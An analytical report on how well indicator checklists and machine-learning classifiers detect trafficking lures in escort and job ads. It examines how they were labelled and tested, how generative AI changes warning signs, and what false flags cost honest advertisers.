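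Defenders of indicators reply that they can help police choose which ads to examine, even if a flag doesn't identify trafficking. Police cannot read every ad, and a list of signs might be a better way to choose than a random draw. Giommoni and Ikwu made this case for their own list in 2021, arguing that ads with more indicators should go first to somebody with better tools for examining them. They also hoped that this would spare independent sex workers unwanted police attention.

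That is a reasonable standard, but a checklist that only counts signs may not meet it. An ad that mentions travel, offers availability at all hours and shows a young-looking person would score three on a traditional checklist, but in the JRSA data all three signs were more common where there was no trafficking. Weighting each sign by how strongly it was linked to trafficking in closed cases would avoid this mistake. The weights would need revising, though, because a trafficker who learns that hidden phone numbers attract attention can write the number plainly. The survivors the team consulted objected to any fixed formula, such as a rule that officers ignore an ad with fewer than eight signs.

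### The same problem in job ads

A program that counted the usual signs of labour trafficking would flag nearly every ad for work abroad. In July 2018, researchers copied a week's ads from darbasuzsienyje.org, a Lithuanian site for jobs abroad. After removing duplicates, they checked the remaining 430 for ten indicators, most of them from the UN's list. They found at least one in 98.4% of the ads. The median ad had three, and 15% had five or more.

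Employer-provided accommodation accounts for much of this. It appeared in 95.1% of the ads and was the only indicator in 78 of the 85 ads that had just one. It counts as an indicator because workers who depend on an employer for housing find it harder to leave. But a Dutch packing plant that hires from Lithuania has to house its workers whether or not it treats them well. The same goes for transport to work and help with settling in.

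Two of the other signs are more informative. The pay appeared to fall below the legal minimum in 20.2% of the ads, and the hours appeared to exceed the legal limit in 16%. These are evidence of a bad job whatever the employer intends, but they do not show deception, because an employer who advertises illegal pay has told the applicant about it. The researchers did not follow up on the ads, so nobody knows whether any led to trafficking.

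Fake offers, by contrast, tend to promise too much money. The Lithuanian researchers did not count unusually high wages as a warning sign, and acknowledged that this could miss a crucial part of labour trafficking. A program that looks for high pay may find recruiters who lie about it, whereas one that looks for low pay will find exploitative employers who state it openly. Both searches can be worth doing, but a single trafficking score would obscure which problem an ad suggests.

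Investigators in Africa have assembled a list for the liars. The researchers behind *Investigating Human Trafficking Recruitment Online* spent two months watching 14 job groups on one social media platform, each with between 1,500 and 143,000 members. They also interviewed staff at the anti-trafficking organisation that monitors these groups and analysed its notes on 15 cases. The suspicious features that they describe are of several kinds:

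- The writing is casual, with mistakes in grammar and spelling, and with emojis such as flags or money.
- The offer is generous for the work, and may include free transport, visas or flights.
- The ad appeals to as many people as possible. It announces hundreds of vacancies or more than three different jobs, and asks for no experience.
- It uses the name of a well-known company, often in the food industry, though such companies rarely recruit in these groups.
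- It repeats a name, phone number, text or place that the investigators know from an earlier case.
- It asks people to leave personal details in the comments, or links to a fake job page.
- The account behind it posts only jobs, has few connections and shows no photo of its owner.

This list fits fake offers better than the UN's does, because it comes from people who work with them every day, but it has not been through anything like the JRSA test. The study describes suspicious ads without measuring how often honest ads in the same groups look the same. Some surely do, since households also post there for cleaners and housekeepers, and a family writing in its second language may well make mistakes and add a smiling face. The organisation treats the signs as a reason to investigate, and its staff look for several at once. They still find it hard to tell trafficking lures from get-rich-quick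 schemes in the same groups.

### What fluent text removes

Generative models affect some of these signs more than others. A model corrects signs in the writing without being asked. Signs in the offer itself change only if the recruiter changes the offer. A text generator can do little about signs that involve the recruiter's accounts, phones and premises.

| Sign | After a model has written the ad |
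|---|---|
| Mistakes in grammar and spelling | Gone |
| Casual tone | Gone, if the recruiter wants a formal one |
| Text repeated from an earlier ad | Largely gone, as each version can have new wording |
| Emojis | Uncertain, since a model can leave them out or add them |
| Very high pay, free flights, no experience needed | Still there, unless the recruiter accepts fewer replies |
| Hundreds of vacancies, or many jobs in one post | Still there, or split across several ads |
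| Name of a well-known company | Still there, with a more convincing text around it |
| Known phone number or place | Still there until the recruiter changes it |
| Request for personal details, or a move to private chat | Still there, as the recruiter needs a way to reach people |
| New account with few connections | Still there, though an invented photo and history can disguise it |

The signs at the top are the ones an ordinary reader notices at a glance. A job seeker who has learned to distrust bad spelling will now trust some ads that would once have put them off. Losing these signs matters less to an experienced investigator, who was already comparing the pay with the usual rate for the job.

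High pay is the most useful of the remaining warning signs because an ad without it is less persuasive. An ad that offers a security guard the normal wage looks safe, but it gives a person with a job no reason to leave home. The organisation's staff need to know what a guard earns in their country to spot an exaggerated offer, and a program would need the same information for every trade and region. A cautious recruiter can promise 20% above the going rate instead of three times the rate. That would get past most thresholds and might still persuade somebody who has been out of work for a year.

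Losing repeated text is probably the largest setback for detection software. Matching a new ad's wording against old cases has taken little effort and required no theory of what traffickers are like. Shared phone numbers and places can still connect ads after the wording changes.

### Could a detector of AI-written text replace them?

If models remove the old signs, the style of AI-written text probably won't be a useful new one. Programs that detect AI-written text estimate from word choice and sentence patterns how likely it is that a model produced a passage. This could help identify trafficking only if lures were much more likely than honest ads to come from a model, and there is little reason to expect that, because honest employers have the same chatbots and also want to save time. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University estimated in 2025 that models had helped to write just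 under a tenth of the text in small firms' job postings by late 2024. The share is probably higher now.

Even a detector that identified AI-written text perfectly would flag mostly honest ads. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 job ads are lures, and that AI wrote half of the lures and a tenth of the honest ads. The detector would flag 50 lures and 990 honest ads, so only about one flag in twenty would point to a lure. It would miss the other 50 lures. The flag becomes less informative as more employers use chatbots, and once employers and traffickers use them at the same rate, it provides no information about trafficking.

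In early tests, AI-text detectors often misclassified the work of people writing in a second language. In 2023, Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average the detectors attributed 61% of them to AI, but they made almost no errors on essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors seem to have treated simple, predictable wording as a sign of AI. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the average fell to about 12%, even though AI had now edited the text.

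Detectors have improved since then. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared four of them in 2025. The three commercial detectors did better than the freely available one, and the best made almost no errors, even on passages of fewer than 50 words. These results weaken the case against detectors, at least for the kinds of text they tested. It is still unclear how well detectors would do on a two-line offer in Swahili or Kinyarwanda, two of the languages in the job-scam messages that OpenAI traced in June 2025. The main difficulty is that even a detector that correctly identifies who wrote an ad can't determine whether the job exists.

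Many ads are also written partly by people and partly by AI. The job scammers Anthropic found used Claude to polish their own English, and an honest employer abroad may do the same. If a household in Nairobi posts an ad in its own imperfect English, the ad shows one of the old warning signs, and if the household asks a chatbot to correct the mistakes, the ad shows the new one.

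## How accurate were the trained classifiers?

Classifiers trained on escort ads have matched their labels about 80% of the time, and some classifiers for job ads more than 90% of the time. Neither figure measures how often a classifier correctly identified trafficking. The labels on escort ads are mostly the opinions of experts, who often disagreed with one another, and the largest study of job ads took its labels from phone numbers. Only a small set of job ads has labels from confirmed cases of forced labour.

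### How researchers build and test a classifier

Several teams have worked with Trafficking-10k, a collection of labelled escort ads that Tong, Jones and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Combating Human Trafficking with Deep Multimodal Models*. The team came from Carnegie Mellon University and Marinus Analytics, and worked as follows:

1. They drew more than 10,000 ads at random from a large store of American and Canadian escort ads.
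2. Three people with experience of trafficking cases, two of them with more than five years of it, read the ads one by one. They answered whether, in their opinion, the ad was suspicious of human trafficking, on a seven-point scale from "Certainly no" to "Certainly yes". They found 3,257 ads suspicious and 6,992 not.
3. The team turned the words into numbers, using a million further ads without labels. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar numbers, so the program can treat "@a$h" much like "cash". An image-recognition network did the same for up to five photos per ad.
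4. The program adjusted its settings until its answers fitted the labels on most of the ads, the training set.
5. The team ran the finished program on held-out ads, which it had not seen in training, and compared its answers with the labels.

A program that has only memorised its training ads does badly in step 5. But the same people labelled the training ads and the held-out ads, so the test cannot show whether their labels were right.

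The table gives the results, along with those of a later model. Accuracy is the share of all ads for which a method's classification matches the label.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call every ad harmless | 68% | – | – |
| 108 keywords from police, with a simple statistical model | 78% | 76% | 47% |
| Tong and colleagues' network (2017) | 80% | 71% | 62% |
| Human readers, scored against the labels | 84% | 77% | 71% |
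| Text and emoji model (2023) | 82% | 78% | 63% |

Because 68% of the ads were labeled harmless, a program that flagged none of them would have been 68% accurate. The network's main advantage over the police keywords was that it found more of the suspicious ads, though its precision was slightly lower. Nearly all of this advantage came from the text. Without the photos, the network's accuracy fell by about one percentage point and its recall stayed the same.

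Summers, Shallenberger and colleagues (2023) describe the 2023 model in *A Multi-Input Machine Learning Approach to Classifying Sex Trafficking*. They obtained a larger version of Trafficking-10k, with 12,350 ads, and trained the model on 80% of it. Marinus Analytics could no longer supply the photos, so the team arranged the emojis from each ad in a grid and used a picture of the grid as the model's image input. This raised accuracy from 0.81 for text alone to 0.82.

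The classifiers were better at picking out the most suspicious ads than at sorting all of them. The version with the most inputs gave 202 of the 2,470 test ads a probability above 0.90 of being suspicious, and the experts had judged 193 of those suspicious. An officer with time for 200 ads would do well to start there, though the other 619 suspicious ads in the test would go unreviewed.

### Whose suspicion?

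The three annotators labelled the same 1,000 ads, and any two of them agreed 83% of the time. Two police officers then labelled some of the same ads, one 500 and the other 100, and agreed with the annotators only 62% of the time. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.62 among themselves and 0.42 with the officers.

Tong and colleagues consider the gap reasonable because officers know only their local ads, while the annotators had seen cases from all over the United States. They may be right, but the software is meant to help police officers, and an officer who checks the ads it flags will often see nothing suspicious in them.

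An earlier experiment produced far less agreement. *A Non-Parametric Learning Approach to Identify Online Human Trafficking* (Alvari, Shakarian and Snyder, 2016) reports that a police officer specialising in trafficking and a trafficking survivor each judged 150 Backpage ads, which the researchers had preselected because they showed warning signs. The officer marked 38 as trafficking and the survivor marked 139, and they gave the same answer on 35. If they had marked the same numbers of ads at random, they would have agreed on about 43.

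Alvari and colleagues then trained a classifier on these labels. It marked 145 further ads as trafficking, and the experts confirmed 134 of them, or 92%. However, the survivor had marked 93% of the first batch as trafficking. The paper gives one confirmed total for both experts. If the survivor's view was enough to confirm an ad, a random draw would have done about as well as the classifier.

These scores measure agreement with annotators' judgments, not with the outcomes of investigations or trials. A program could therefore count as correct for flagging a consenting woman's ad or passing over a trafficked woman's ad, as long as the annotators had judged the ad the same way. Summers and colleagues define precision as the probability that a flagged ad is "truly" sex trafficking, but in their data an ad counts as trafficking if an annotator answered at least "Weakly yes".

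The annotators' suspicions may differ greatly from actual trafficking. They found 32% of a random sample of ads suspicious, while the 2015 estimate linked 5.5% of escort ads to trafficking. If that estimate is right, at least four in five of the ads they suspected were unrelated to trafficking. A classifier that matched their labels perfectly would make the same mistakes.

### Learning the source instead of the crime

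Researchers can avoid relying on opinion by labelling ads using phone numbers that police or others have linked to trafficking. In 2019, Esfahani and colleagues labelled 4,385 of 10,000 ads this way. Their best model found 69% of the linked ads at a precision of 85%, according to Summers and colleagues. The teams in DARPA's Memex programme used the same method on a much larger scale, with numbers from police cases, and found a different problem.

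The positive examples came from a few police forces that could share cases only from their own regions, while the negative examples were drawn at random from the whole collection. The two sets therefore differed in where the ads came from as well as in whether police had suspected trafficking. If police in one city had supplied many of the cases, a classifier could score well by learning to treat the city's name as a sign of trafficking, a problem Hundman and colleagues warned about. Testing on held-out ads would not have exposed this, because the team had gathered the test ads in a similar way to the training ads.

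They demonstrated the problem with a count of 601,051 labelled ads by website:

| Website | Positive ads | Negative ads |
|---|---|---|
| Backpage | 165,686 | 125,467 |
| Other sites | 155,271 | 154,627 |
| Share from Backpage | 51.6% | 44.8% |

If the website had nothing to do with the label, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 samples, but with 600,000 ads even a trivial gap would pass that test. The gap of seven percentage points is real but not much use to a classifier by itself. A program that called every Backpage ad trafficking and every other ad harmless would be right 53.3% of the time, compared with 53.4% for one that called every ad trafficking. The danger is that a classifier can combine many hints like this, such as the website, city, area code and date.

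Hundman and colleagues present the count as a simplified demonstration. They did not measure how much the bias had inflated their models' scores, and they acknowledge that it made the models difficult to compare and validate. They report no headline accuracy figure.

It does describe two other ways a score can come out too high. Escort ads are often copied, with the same text or pictures appearing in several accounts. If one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, the classifier only has to recognise the copy. A classifier can also use the number of ads in a group to tell police cases from random groups, if the police cases tend to be larger or smaller.

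To reduce bias, the team sampled extra negative ads to match the positive ones in website, location and group size, and used clustering to keep copies of an ad together. They also considered deleting place names from the text, which works only if the software finds nearly all of them. They preferred simpler models to deep neural networks so that they could see which words a model relied on most. These measures help only against biases that someone has already thought of.

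The largest change came from police officers, who told the researchers in long conversations that they wanted specific clues, not a single risk score. *FlagIt* (Kejriwal, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes the software the team developed to find five such clues: customers visiting the escort, the escort visiting customers, movement between cities, risky services, and several women in one ad.

For each clue, experts wrote simple word patterns that counted for or against it and marked the ones they were sure about. The researchers used the patterns to pick a varied set of about 140 sentences, labelled these by hand and trained a classifier on them. They then had the classifier label the sentences it was most certain about and trained it again on the larger set. The average F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, was just under 80%. Precision would be lower on the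 real collection, where often more than 90% of sentences lack the clue, because the test had about equal numbers of sentences with and without it.

A clue of this kind is easier to check than a risk score, because anyone can read the sentence and see whether the woman is visiting from another city. The officer still has to decide what that means. Kejriwal and colleagues believed that movement and multiple women were highly correlated with organised sex trafficking. The later JRSA study of closed cases supported neither belief, so a program can detect a clue accurately even when the clue is weak evidence of trafficking.

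### A phone number as the label

The closest test on job ads is *The Trafficker's Pitch*, which Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) published in May. They started with 96 Craigslist job ads and found ten Chinese- and Russian-language job boards that had reposted them, all for work in the United States. They also found an escort site that shared a phone number with one of the ads. They then searched Google for the phone numbers on these sites to see where else they appeared.

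Zhou and colleagues labelled a job ad risky if its phone number also appeared on an escort site, and safe otherwise. Police look for the same link, and *Unmasking Human Trafficking Risk in Commercial Sex Supply Chains with Machine Learning* (Ramchandani, Bastani and Wyatt, 2025) had already used a similar rule, treating an offer of non-sexual work as deceptive if the same entity also sold sex. After removing duplicates, Zhou and colleagues had 85,841 ads, of which 2,816 were labelled risky.

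The team deleted the phone numbers from the text so that a classifier could not simply look them up. They used two multilingual language models to turn each ad into a list of numbers, then trained four kinds of classifier on these lists. They did this once with equal numbers of safe and risky ads and once with many more safe ads than risky ones. The team then combined the classifiers' votes on each ad.

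The paper's text gives the combined classifier 99% precision and 94% recall on risky ads, but its results table lists 96% precision and 99% recall. With the figures in the text, one in 100 flags is wrong and the classifier misses six in 100 risky ads. With those in the table, four in 100 flags are wrong and it misses one in 100 risky ads. The table's F1 score of 0.96 fits the figures in the text better, unless the table averages over safe and risky ads.

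Whichever pair is right, it measures how well the program guesses from the wording of a job ad whether the ad's phone number also appears on an escort site. Zhou and colleagues state that the label is not a direct observation of trafficking. Elsewhere they are less careful, and conclude from the high precision that nearly all the flagged ads correspond to "true trafficking-related content".

The program may have learned mainly to recognize massage ads. After training it, the researchers ran it on their job posts to see what risky ads had in common. It marked roughly 11,000 posts as risky, and 9,558 of them offered massage work. It flagged about 60% of all massage ads and about 1% of other ads. A rule that flagged every ad containing the word "massage" might have produced similar results.

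The Memex problem may also have affected this study. To get more risky examples, the researchers added web pages that Google had found because they carried a risky phone number. Ten of the twenty job boards in the final collection contributed only risky posts. These 2,872 posts made up 44% of the risky posts before the team removed duplicates. A classifier that recognised the house style of those ten boards would look very accurate. The team tested the classifiers by repeatedly holding out a fifth of the ads, and describes no test on a job board that was left out of the training data.

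### What the phone number misses

Most of the lures described so far would count as safe under this label. A recruiter for a scam compound has no reason to advertise on an escort site, and neither does a dishonest agent who recruits farm workers or sends housekeepers to the Gulf. A recruiter who does sell sex can avoid the label by using separate phone numbers for job ads and escort ads. An ad that gives only an email address or a Telegram name can never be labeled risky, because there is no phone number to look up.

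These omissions do more harm than ordinary gaps in the data. The classifier trains on the missed ads as examples of safe ones, so it learns not to flag the wording of a farm lure. The omissions also distort the study's findings about recruiters. The study found phone contact strongly associated with risky ads, partly because an ad needed a phone number to be labelled risky.

The risky label also applies to ads from people who have trafficked nobody. The link shows that somebody connected with the phone number sells sex or advertises it, but it doesn't show force or deception. If two sex workers advertised for a receptionist on their usual number, the ad would be labeled risky. An ad that openly offered sex work would be too, though it deceives nobody. Zhou and colleagues left sex work out of their comparison of industries for that reason, although many of those ads had the risky label. Phone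 companies also reassign old numbers, so a restaurant's ad could be labeled risky because an escort once had its number.

To check the label, the team had people read 420 of the ads and look for indicators of trafficking, such as vague job descriptions, promises of high pay and requests to make contact off the site. They found at least one indicator in 239 of 250 risky ads (95.6%) and in 9 of 170 safe ones (5.3%). The difference is large, but both the label and the indicators are proxies for trafficking.

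They also drew their indicators from the Lithuanian study, in which 98.4% of ads had at least one. The two lists must have differed in practice, since that study did not count high pay. Even so, 5.3% is surprisingly low for job boards where ads commonly give only a phone number. The paper does not report whether the readers knew which ads had the risky label. If they did, they may have read those more closely.

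Zhou and colleagues warn that honest businesses reuse phone numbers, and that wrong flags could fall mainly on stigmatised trades such as massage and modelling. They want a person to review each flagged ad before anyone acts on it. They also note that their data miss recruitment in encrypted or invitation-only channels, and that the program ignores pictures and payments.

### Asking a language model instead

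A large language model can sort ads from a written description of the task, without training on labelled examples. Zhou and colleagues tried this with four models. In one prompt, they asked the model to look for signs of human trafficking or forced labour. In a longer prompt, they added an example and rules based on UN guidance. Under these rules, the model should mark an ad risky if at least two of the following applied: no identifiable employer or professional contact, unclear pay, vague duties, and problematic screening or unrealistic claims.

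| Model | Accuracy, short prompt | Accuracy, prompt with rules and an example |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gemini | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The trained classifiers mostly scored between 0.8 and 0.9, and the combined one scored 0.94. The researchers conclude that prompting is less sensitive to the subtle signals of trafficking. They also conclude that rules and an example help, but their table supports this only for the two Qwen models.

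The numbers are hard to interpret, partly because accuracy depends heavily on the mix of safe and risky ads, which the paper does not give for this test. If four in five ads were safe, a model that called everything safe would have scored 0.80. The smallest model's accuracy of 0.12 is so low that reversing all its answers would have given 0.88. It must have called almost every safe ad risky, or most of the ads must have been risky. With the longer prompt, the same model beat one more than ten times its size.

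More importantly, the researchers instructed the models to look for signs of trafficking but scored their answers against the phone-number label. A model that correctly flagged a fake farm job would have been marked wrong. The trained classifiers had thousands of examples from which to learn the patterns that predicted the label. A stronger model would follow the instructions better, but it could not determine from the text who else had used a phone number.

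In one answer printed in the paper, the model also seems to confuse a scam with a trafficking lure. The ad offered 500 to 900 dollars a day for a "Freedom Machines Program", with no experience needed, and asked applicants to make a small investment in themselves. The model marked it risky, citing the unrealistic earnings, the urgency and the upfront payment. Those concerns were sensible, and a job site might well want to remove the ad, but it looks like a job scam or a get-rich-quick scheme rather than a trafficking lure.

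### Job ads with confirmed outcomes

*Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (Siraj, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained on ads that are known to have led to forced labour. Two charities, Causeway in Britain and Migration Dristi in Nepal and Bangladesh, supplied 164 ads from their casework. In each case, somebody had answered the ad, got the job and ended up in conditions that met the ILO's signs of forced labour. The researchers never saw the case files, so the labels rest on the charities' judgement of what happened to each person, not of how the ad looked. For comparison, the team collected 300 ads from employers whom the charities' experts had vetted.

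The classifier used the text and the picture in each ad. The researchers tested it on 93 held-out ads, 33 of them deceptive. An analyst who read the 33 ads it ranked as riskiest would have found 30 deceptive ones, compared with 16 if the ads were ranked by counting warning words and about 12 if they were picked at random. The classifier ranked all 33 deceptive ads in its top 37.

Some of the comparisons between honest and deceptive ads contradict common advice. Spelling mistakes were about as frequent in honest ads as in deceptive ones, although investigators in Africa list them as a warning sign. Urgent wording and words about money were more common in the honest ads. The deceptive ads were shorter, used simpler words and had blurrier pictures. They were also far more likely to mention a visa or sponsorship (48.8% against 3.7%), and 28.7% mentioned a work permit, which no honest ad did.

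The gap in visa wording should worry anyone who wants to use the classifier. Siraj and colleagues explain that exploiters who recruit for work abroad have to mention visas, while legitimate employers who advertise jobs at home almost never do. The two groups therefore advertised different kinds of jobs, even though the team had tried to match them by industry, route and skill level. The classifier may partly have learned to distinguish jobs abroad from jobs at home, and honest employers who recruit abroad, such as a Canadian farm hiring in Nepal, have to mention visas too.

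The researchers acknowledge that their choice of honest ads may have made the task too easy. The program might flag small firms and charities because they also write plainly and use poor photos. The researchers recommend that a high score lead to further checks instead of automatic removal, and they want fairness tests before large-scale use.

A related University of Leeds project, which shares three of the researchers, suggests how much the choice of comparison ads matters. LIDA's *Spotting high-risk job ads on social media to mitigate labour exploitation* again used ads known to have led to exploitation as its positive examples, but compared them with ads whose outcome nobody knew. The program found 77% of the exploitative ads and flagged 32% of the others. In the test with vetted employers, only four of the 60 honest ads were among the top 37. The comparison is rough because the Leeds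 project used a simpler program and some of the unknown ads it flagged may have been exploitative. But the ads on an ordinary job site look more like the unknown ads than like those from vetted employers.

Other classifiers for job ads have weaker labels. A study of unskilled jobs in the Netherlands (Van Den Heuvel, 2022) used discrepancies in pay as a stand-in for exploitation; Siraj and colleagues put its F1 score at 0.61. *EXPLOIT Scan* (Pradhan and Shehory, 2026), a poster from January, presents a program still in development that first labels ads automatically using an expert word list. The list counts "bonus", "shift" and "flexible hours" as signs of excessive hours, though many honest employers use these words. The list alone found 31% of the exploitative ads. A classifier trained on the list's labels found 69%, and after people had labelled 50 of the ads it was least sure about, it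 found 75%, with an accuracy of 0.77. These results were again measured against people's judgements of the ads.

The ads from the charities date from April 2022 to April 2024, so humans probably wrote many of them. Their simple vocabulary was the classifier's strongest signal, and Siraj and colleagues name it as the one most vulnerable to AI. They had reasoned that a recruiter without a professional background could not easily fake a professional vocabulary, but a chatbot can supply one. The visa wording would remain, since an ad for work abroad makes little sense without it. Researchers could easily measure how much AI rewriting weakens the classifier by having a language model rewrite the 33 deceptive test ads and running the classifier again. None of these teams reports trying this.

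## How many honest ads would be flagged?

On an ordinary job site, where lures are rare, even a very accurate classifier would probably flag about ten honest ads for every lure. This can happen when it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of honest ads, because there are so many of them. The harm from these wrong flags depends on whose ads they are and on what a site or the police do with them.

### A million job ads

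The best published figures for job ads make a generous starting point. Zhou and colleagues give their combined classifier 99% precision and 94% recall on ads whose phone numbers also appeared on escort sites. Suppose that it would find real lures just as well, which nobody has shown, and that half the ads in the test were risky. The second assumption matters because the paper does not give the mix for this result. The false positive rate then follows:

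1. Take 1,000 risky and 1,000 safe test ads. At 94% recall, the classifier flags 940 of the risky ones.
2. If those 940 are 99% of all flags, there are about 949.5 flags, so about 9.5 of them are safe ads.
3. That is 9.5 of 1,000 safe ads, or 0.95%.

Recall and the false positive rate each describe one kind of ad, so they stay the same when the mix changes, as long as the ads themselves are similar. Precision does not. Here is what the same classifier would do with a million ads:

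| Lures in a million ads | Lures flagged | Honest ads flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 (3.3%) | 31,020 | 9,180 | 77% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,400 | 9,400 | 50% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 940 | 9,490 | 9% |
| 100 (0.01%) | 94 | 9,490 | 1% |

As lures become rarer, the number of lures flagged falls, but the number of honest ads flagged hardly changes. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains the same problem in medical tests for rare diseases.

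The 3.3% in the top row is the share of risky ads in Zhou and colleagues' collection, and it is probably too high for an ordinary site. Without the web pages they added to get more risky examples, it would have been 1.9%. One lure per 1,000 ads is only a round number for illustration.

The share of risky ads in the test set also matters a great deal. If it was only a fifth, the false positive rate would be 0.24%, and precision at one lure per 1,000 ads would be 28%. If it was half, but the figures in the paper's results table (96% precision, 99% recall) are the correct ones, the false positive rate would be 4.1%, and precision at the same lure rate would be about 2%.

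The University of Leeds classifier, whose test was harder, would do much worse. It had 77% recall and flagged 32% of ads of unknown outcome. At those rates, a million ads containing 1,000 lures would produce about 320,000 flags, of which 770 would be lures.

### The time it takes to check

Suppose a reviewer needs six minutes per flagged ad to read it, look up the employer and search for the phone number. If one ad in 1,000 is a lure, checking the 10,400 flagged ads would take 1,040 hours, or half a year of full-time work for one person. That is a little over an hour for each lure found. Checking the Leeds classifier's flags would take 32,000 hours, or about 42 hours per lure.

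An hour per lure is short by police standards. In May 2026, 14 officers from seven countries spent four days looking for trafficking linked to content subscription sites and identified 34 suspicious cases and 27 potential victims, according to INTERPOL's *Police ‘hackathon’ identifies sexual exploitation networks on content subscription sites* (2026). At eight hours a day, that is about 13 hours per suspicious case. The Brussels Times' *EU-backed raid uncovers potential links to trafficking networks on messaging apps* (2026) reports that 40 experts met in Amsterdam for three days in September and identified 51 potential victims, or about 19 hours per potential victim. These teams also traced links between profiles and phone numbers, so the comparison is loose. Still, even a list on which nine in ten flags are wrong could save investigators time.

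It saves time only if the reviewer can pick out the lures. A reviewer may be able to spot an invented company in six minutes, but not find out how a real farm treats its workers. A reviewer who recognised every lure but misjudged one in ten honest ads would pass on about 950 honest ads along with the 940 lures.

The workload for escort ads would be larger still. Judging by its precision and recall, the 2017 network trained on Trafficking-10k flagged about 28% of ads. At that rate, 150,000 escort ads a day would produce about 42,000 flags, enough to occupy 520 reviewers for eight hours every day.

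### When AI adds more ads

Generative models make it easier to post both lures and honest ads. The evidence of criminal use is only impressionistic. Europol, the EU's police agency, said in October 2025 that experts in a joint operation had detected an increase in AI-generated ads meant to lure victims, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí join Europol in major operation uncovering online human trafficking*.

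*Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, by Wiles and Horton, describes an experiment on honest employers in which an online labour market offered AI-written first drafts of job posts to a randomly chosen group. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but the number of workers hired did not rise. The extra posts came from employers who were less intent on hiring.

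Starting from one lure per 1,000 ads, growth in either kind of ad has very different effects:

| What grows | Flags | Precision | Review hours | Lures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,400 | 9% | 1,040 | 60 |
| Lures, tenfold | 18,900 | 50% | 1,890 | 600 |
| Honest ads, tenfold | 95,800 | 1% | 9,580 | 60 |
| Both, tenfold | 104,000 | 9% | 10,400 | 600 |

Tenfold growth in honest ads is unlikely, because employers have a limited number of jobs to fill. A 19% rise, as in the experiment, would add about 180 review hours. Many employers who use AI would have advertised without it.

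Traffickers have no such limit. If they post ten times as many lures, precision rises to 50%, and a site that tracked only precision would conclude that its classifier had improved, even though ten times as many lures were getting through. A recruiter who posts one lure has a 6% chance of getting it past the classifier. With ten versions, the chance that at least one gets past is 46% if the classifier's errors on them are independent. The real chance is probably lower, because versions of the same offer have a lot in common.

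The table's figures also depend on the classifier working as well as before. Wiles and Horton found that the AI-assisted posts were more generic and less informative, and vague job descriptions are a common warning sign of a lure. Honest ads could therefore look more suspicious while lures become more polished. If the false positive rate doubled, precision would fall from 9% to about 5%. Halving recall would reduce precision by the same amount, but it would also leave more than half of the lures online.

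### Massage jobs and jobs for women

An average error rate is a poor guide to a particular employer's risk of being wrongly flagged. The classifier that Zhou and colleagues built flagged 60% of massage ads (9,558 of 16,041), 10% of modelling ads (43 of 417) and 0.7% of clerical ads (262 of 37,246). Nobody knows how many of these flags were wrong, but many of those on massage ads must have been. If half of the massage ads were lures and the classifier caught every one, it still flagged about 1,500 of the 8,000 honest ads, or 19%, twenty times the average error rate of 0.95%. If one massage ad in ten was a lure, it wrongly flagged at least 55% of the honest ones.

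Flag rates also differed by gender. The classifier flagged 44.6% of ads that asked only for women and 30.7% of those that asked for couples, compared with 3.5% of those with no stated preference. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that recruiters who target women or couples pose a higher risk, but the massage trade may explain much of the gap. Only about 1,450 of the flagged ads were outside that trade, so at least 4,200 of the 5,654 flagged ads for women must have been massage ads. A site that treated a request for women as a further warning sign would be counting the massage trade twice.

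The classifier's flag rate also varied by state, from 67% of ads for jobs in Pennsylvania (423 of 633) to only 2.9% of those for jobs in California. Zhou and colleagues suggest that fewer honest recruiters use these small job boards in states like Pennsylvania. The way they collected the ads may also have contributed, since more than half of the safe posts came from two Californian boards.

A site could require stronger evidence before flagging massage ads, so that honest massage employers were flagged no more often than honest offices. The classifier would then miss more lures in a trade that may well have more of them. To weigh these errors against each other, the site would need a sample of massage job ads with known outcomes.

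### What a wrong flag costs

A classifier gives each ad a score, and its operator acts on ads that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more lures but also more honest ads. Let *p* be the chance that an ad is a lure, *B* the harm that acting on a lure prevents, and *C* the harm that acting on an honest ad causes. Acting does more good than harm on average if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*). Someone who would accept up to nine wrong removals for each correct one should remove an ad if its chance of being a lure is above 10%.

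The right threshold therefore differs from one action to another. The ratios in this table are illustrations, and a site or a police force would have to settle on its own:

| Action | What an honest advertiser may lose | Wrong actions accepted for each right one | Act if the chance of a lure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Some applicants | 99 | 1% |
| Removing the ad | Days or weeks of applications | 9 | 10% |
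| Closing the account | Every ad, and contact with applicants | 3 | 25% |
| Police visit | Customers, staff and reputation | 1 | 50% |

On these ratios, a list in which 9% of ads are correctly flagged would justify warning labels but not quite removal. Closing accounts or sending police would require much stronger evidence, either from a higher flagging threshold or from a reviewer who has checked the employer.

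The classifier's score is not the same as *p*. If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of safe and risky ads, a score of 0.99 means the odds that an ad is risky are 99 to 1 in a stream with that mix. With one lure for every 999 honest ads, the odds fall to 99 to 999, or a 9% chance. A site that closed accounts at a score of 0.99, believing it was 99% sure, would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

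Sites can reverse a wrong label or removal. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. The figure covers all kinds of content and only decisions that users contested, so it is not an error rate for job ads. Appeals still correct many mistakes, but an employer who needs to hire quickly may get the ad back too late. Closing an account can also hurt an honest business more than a trafficker, who may have several accounts.

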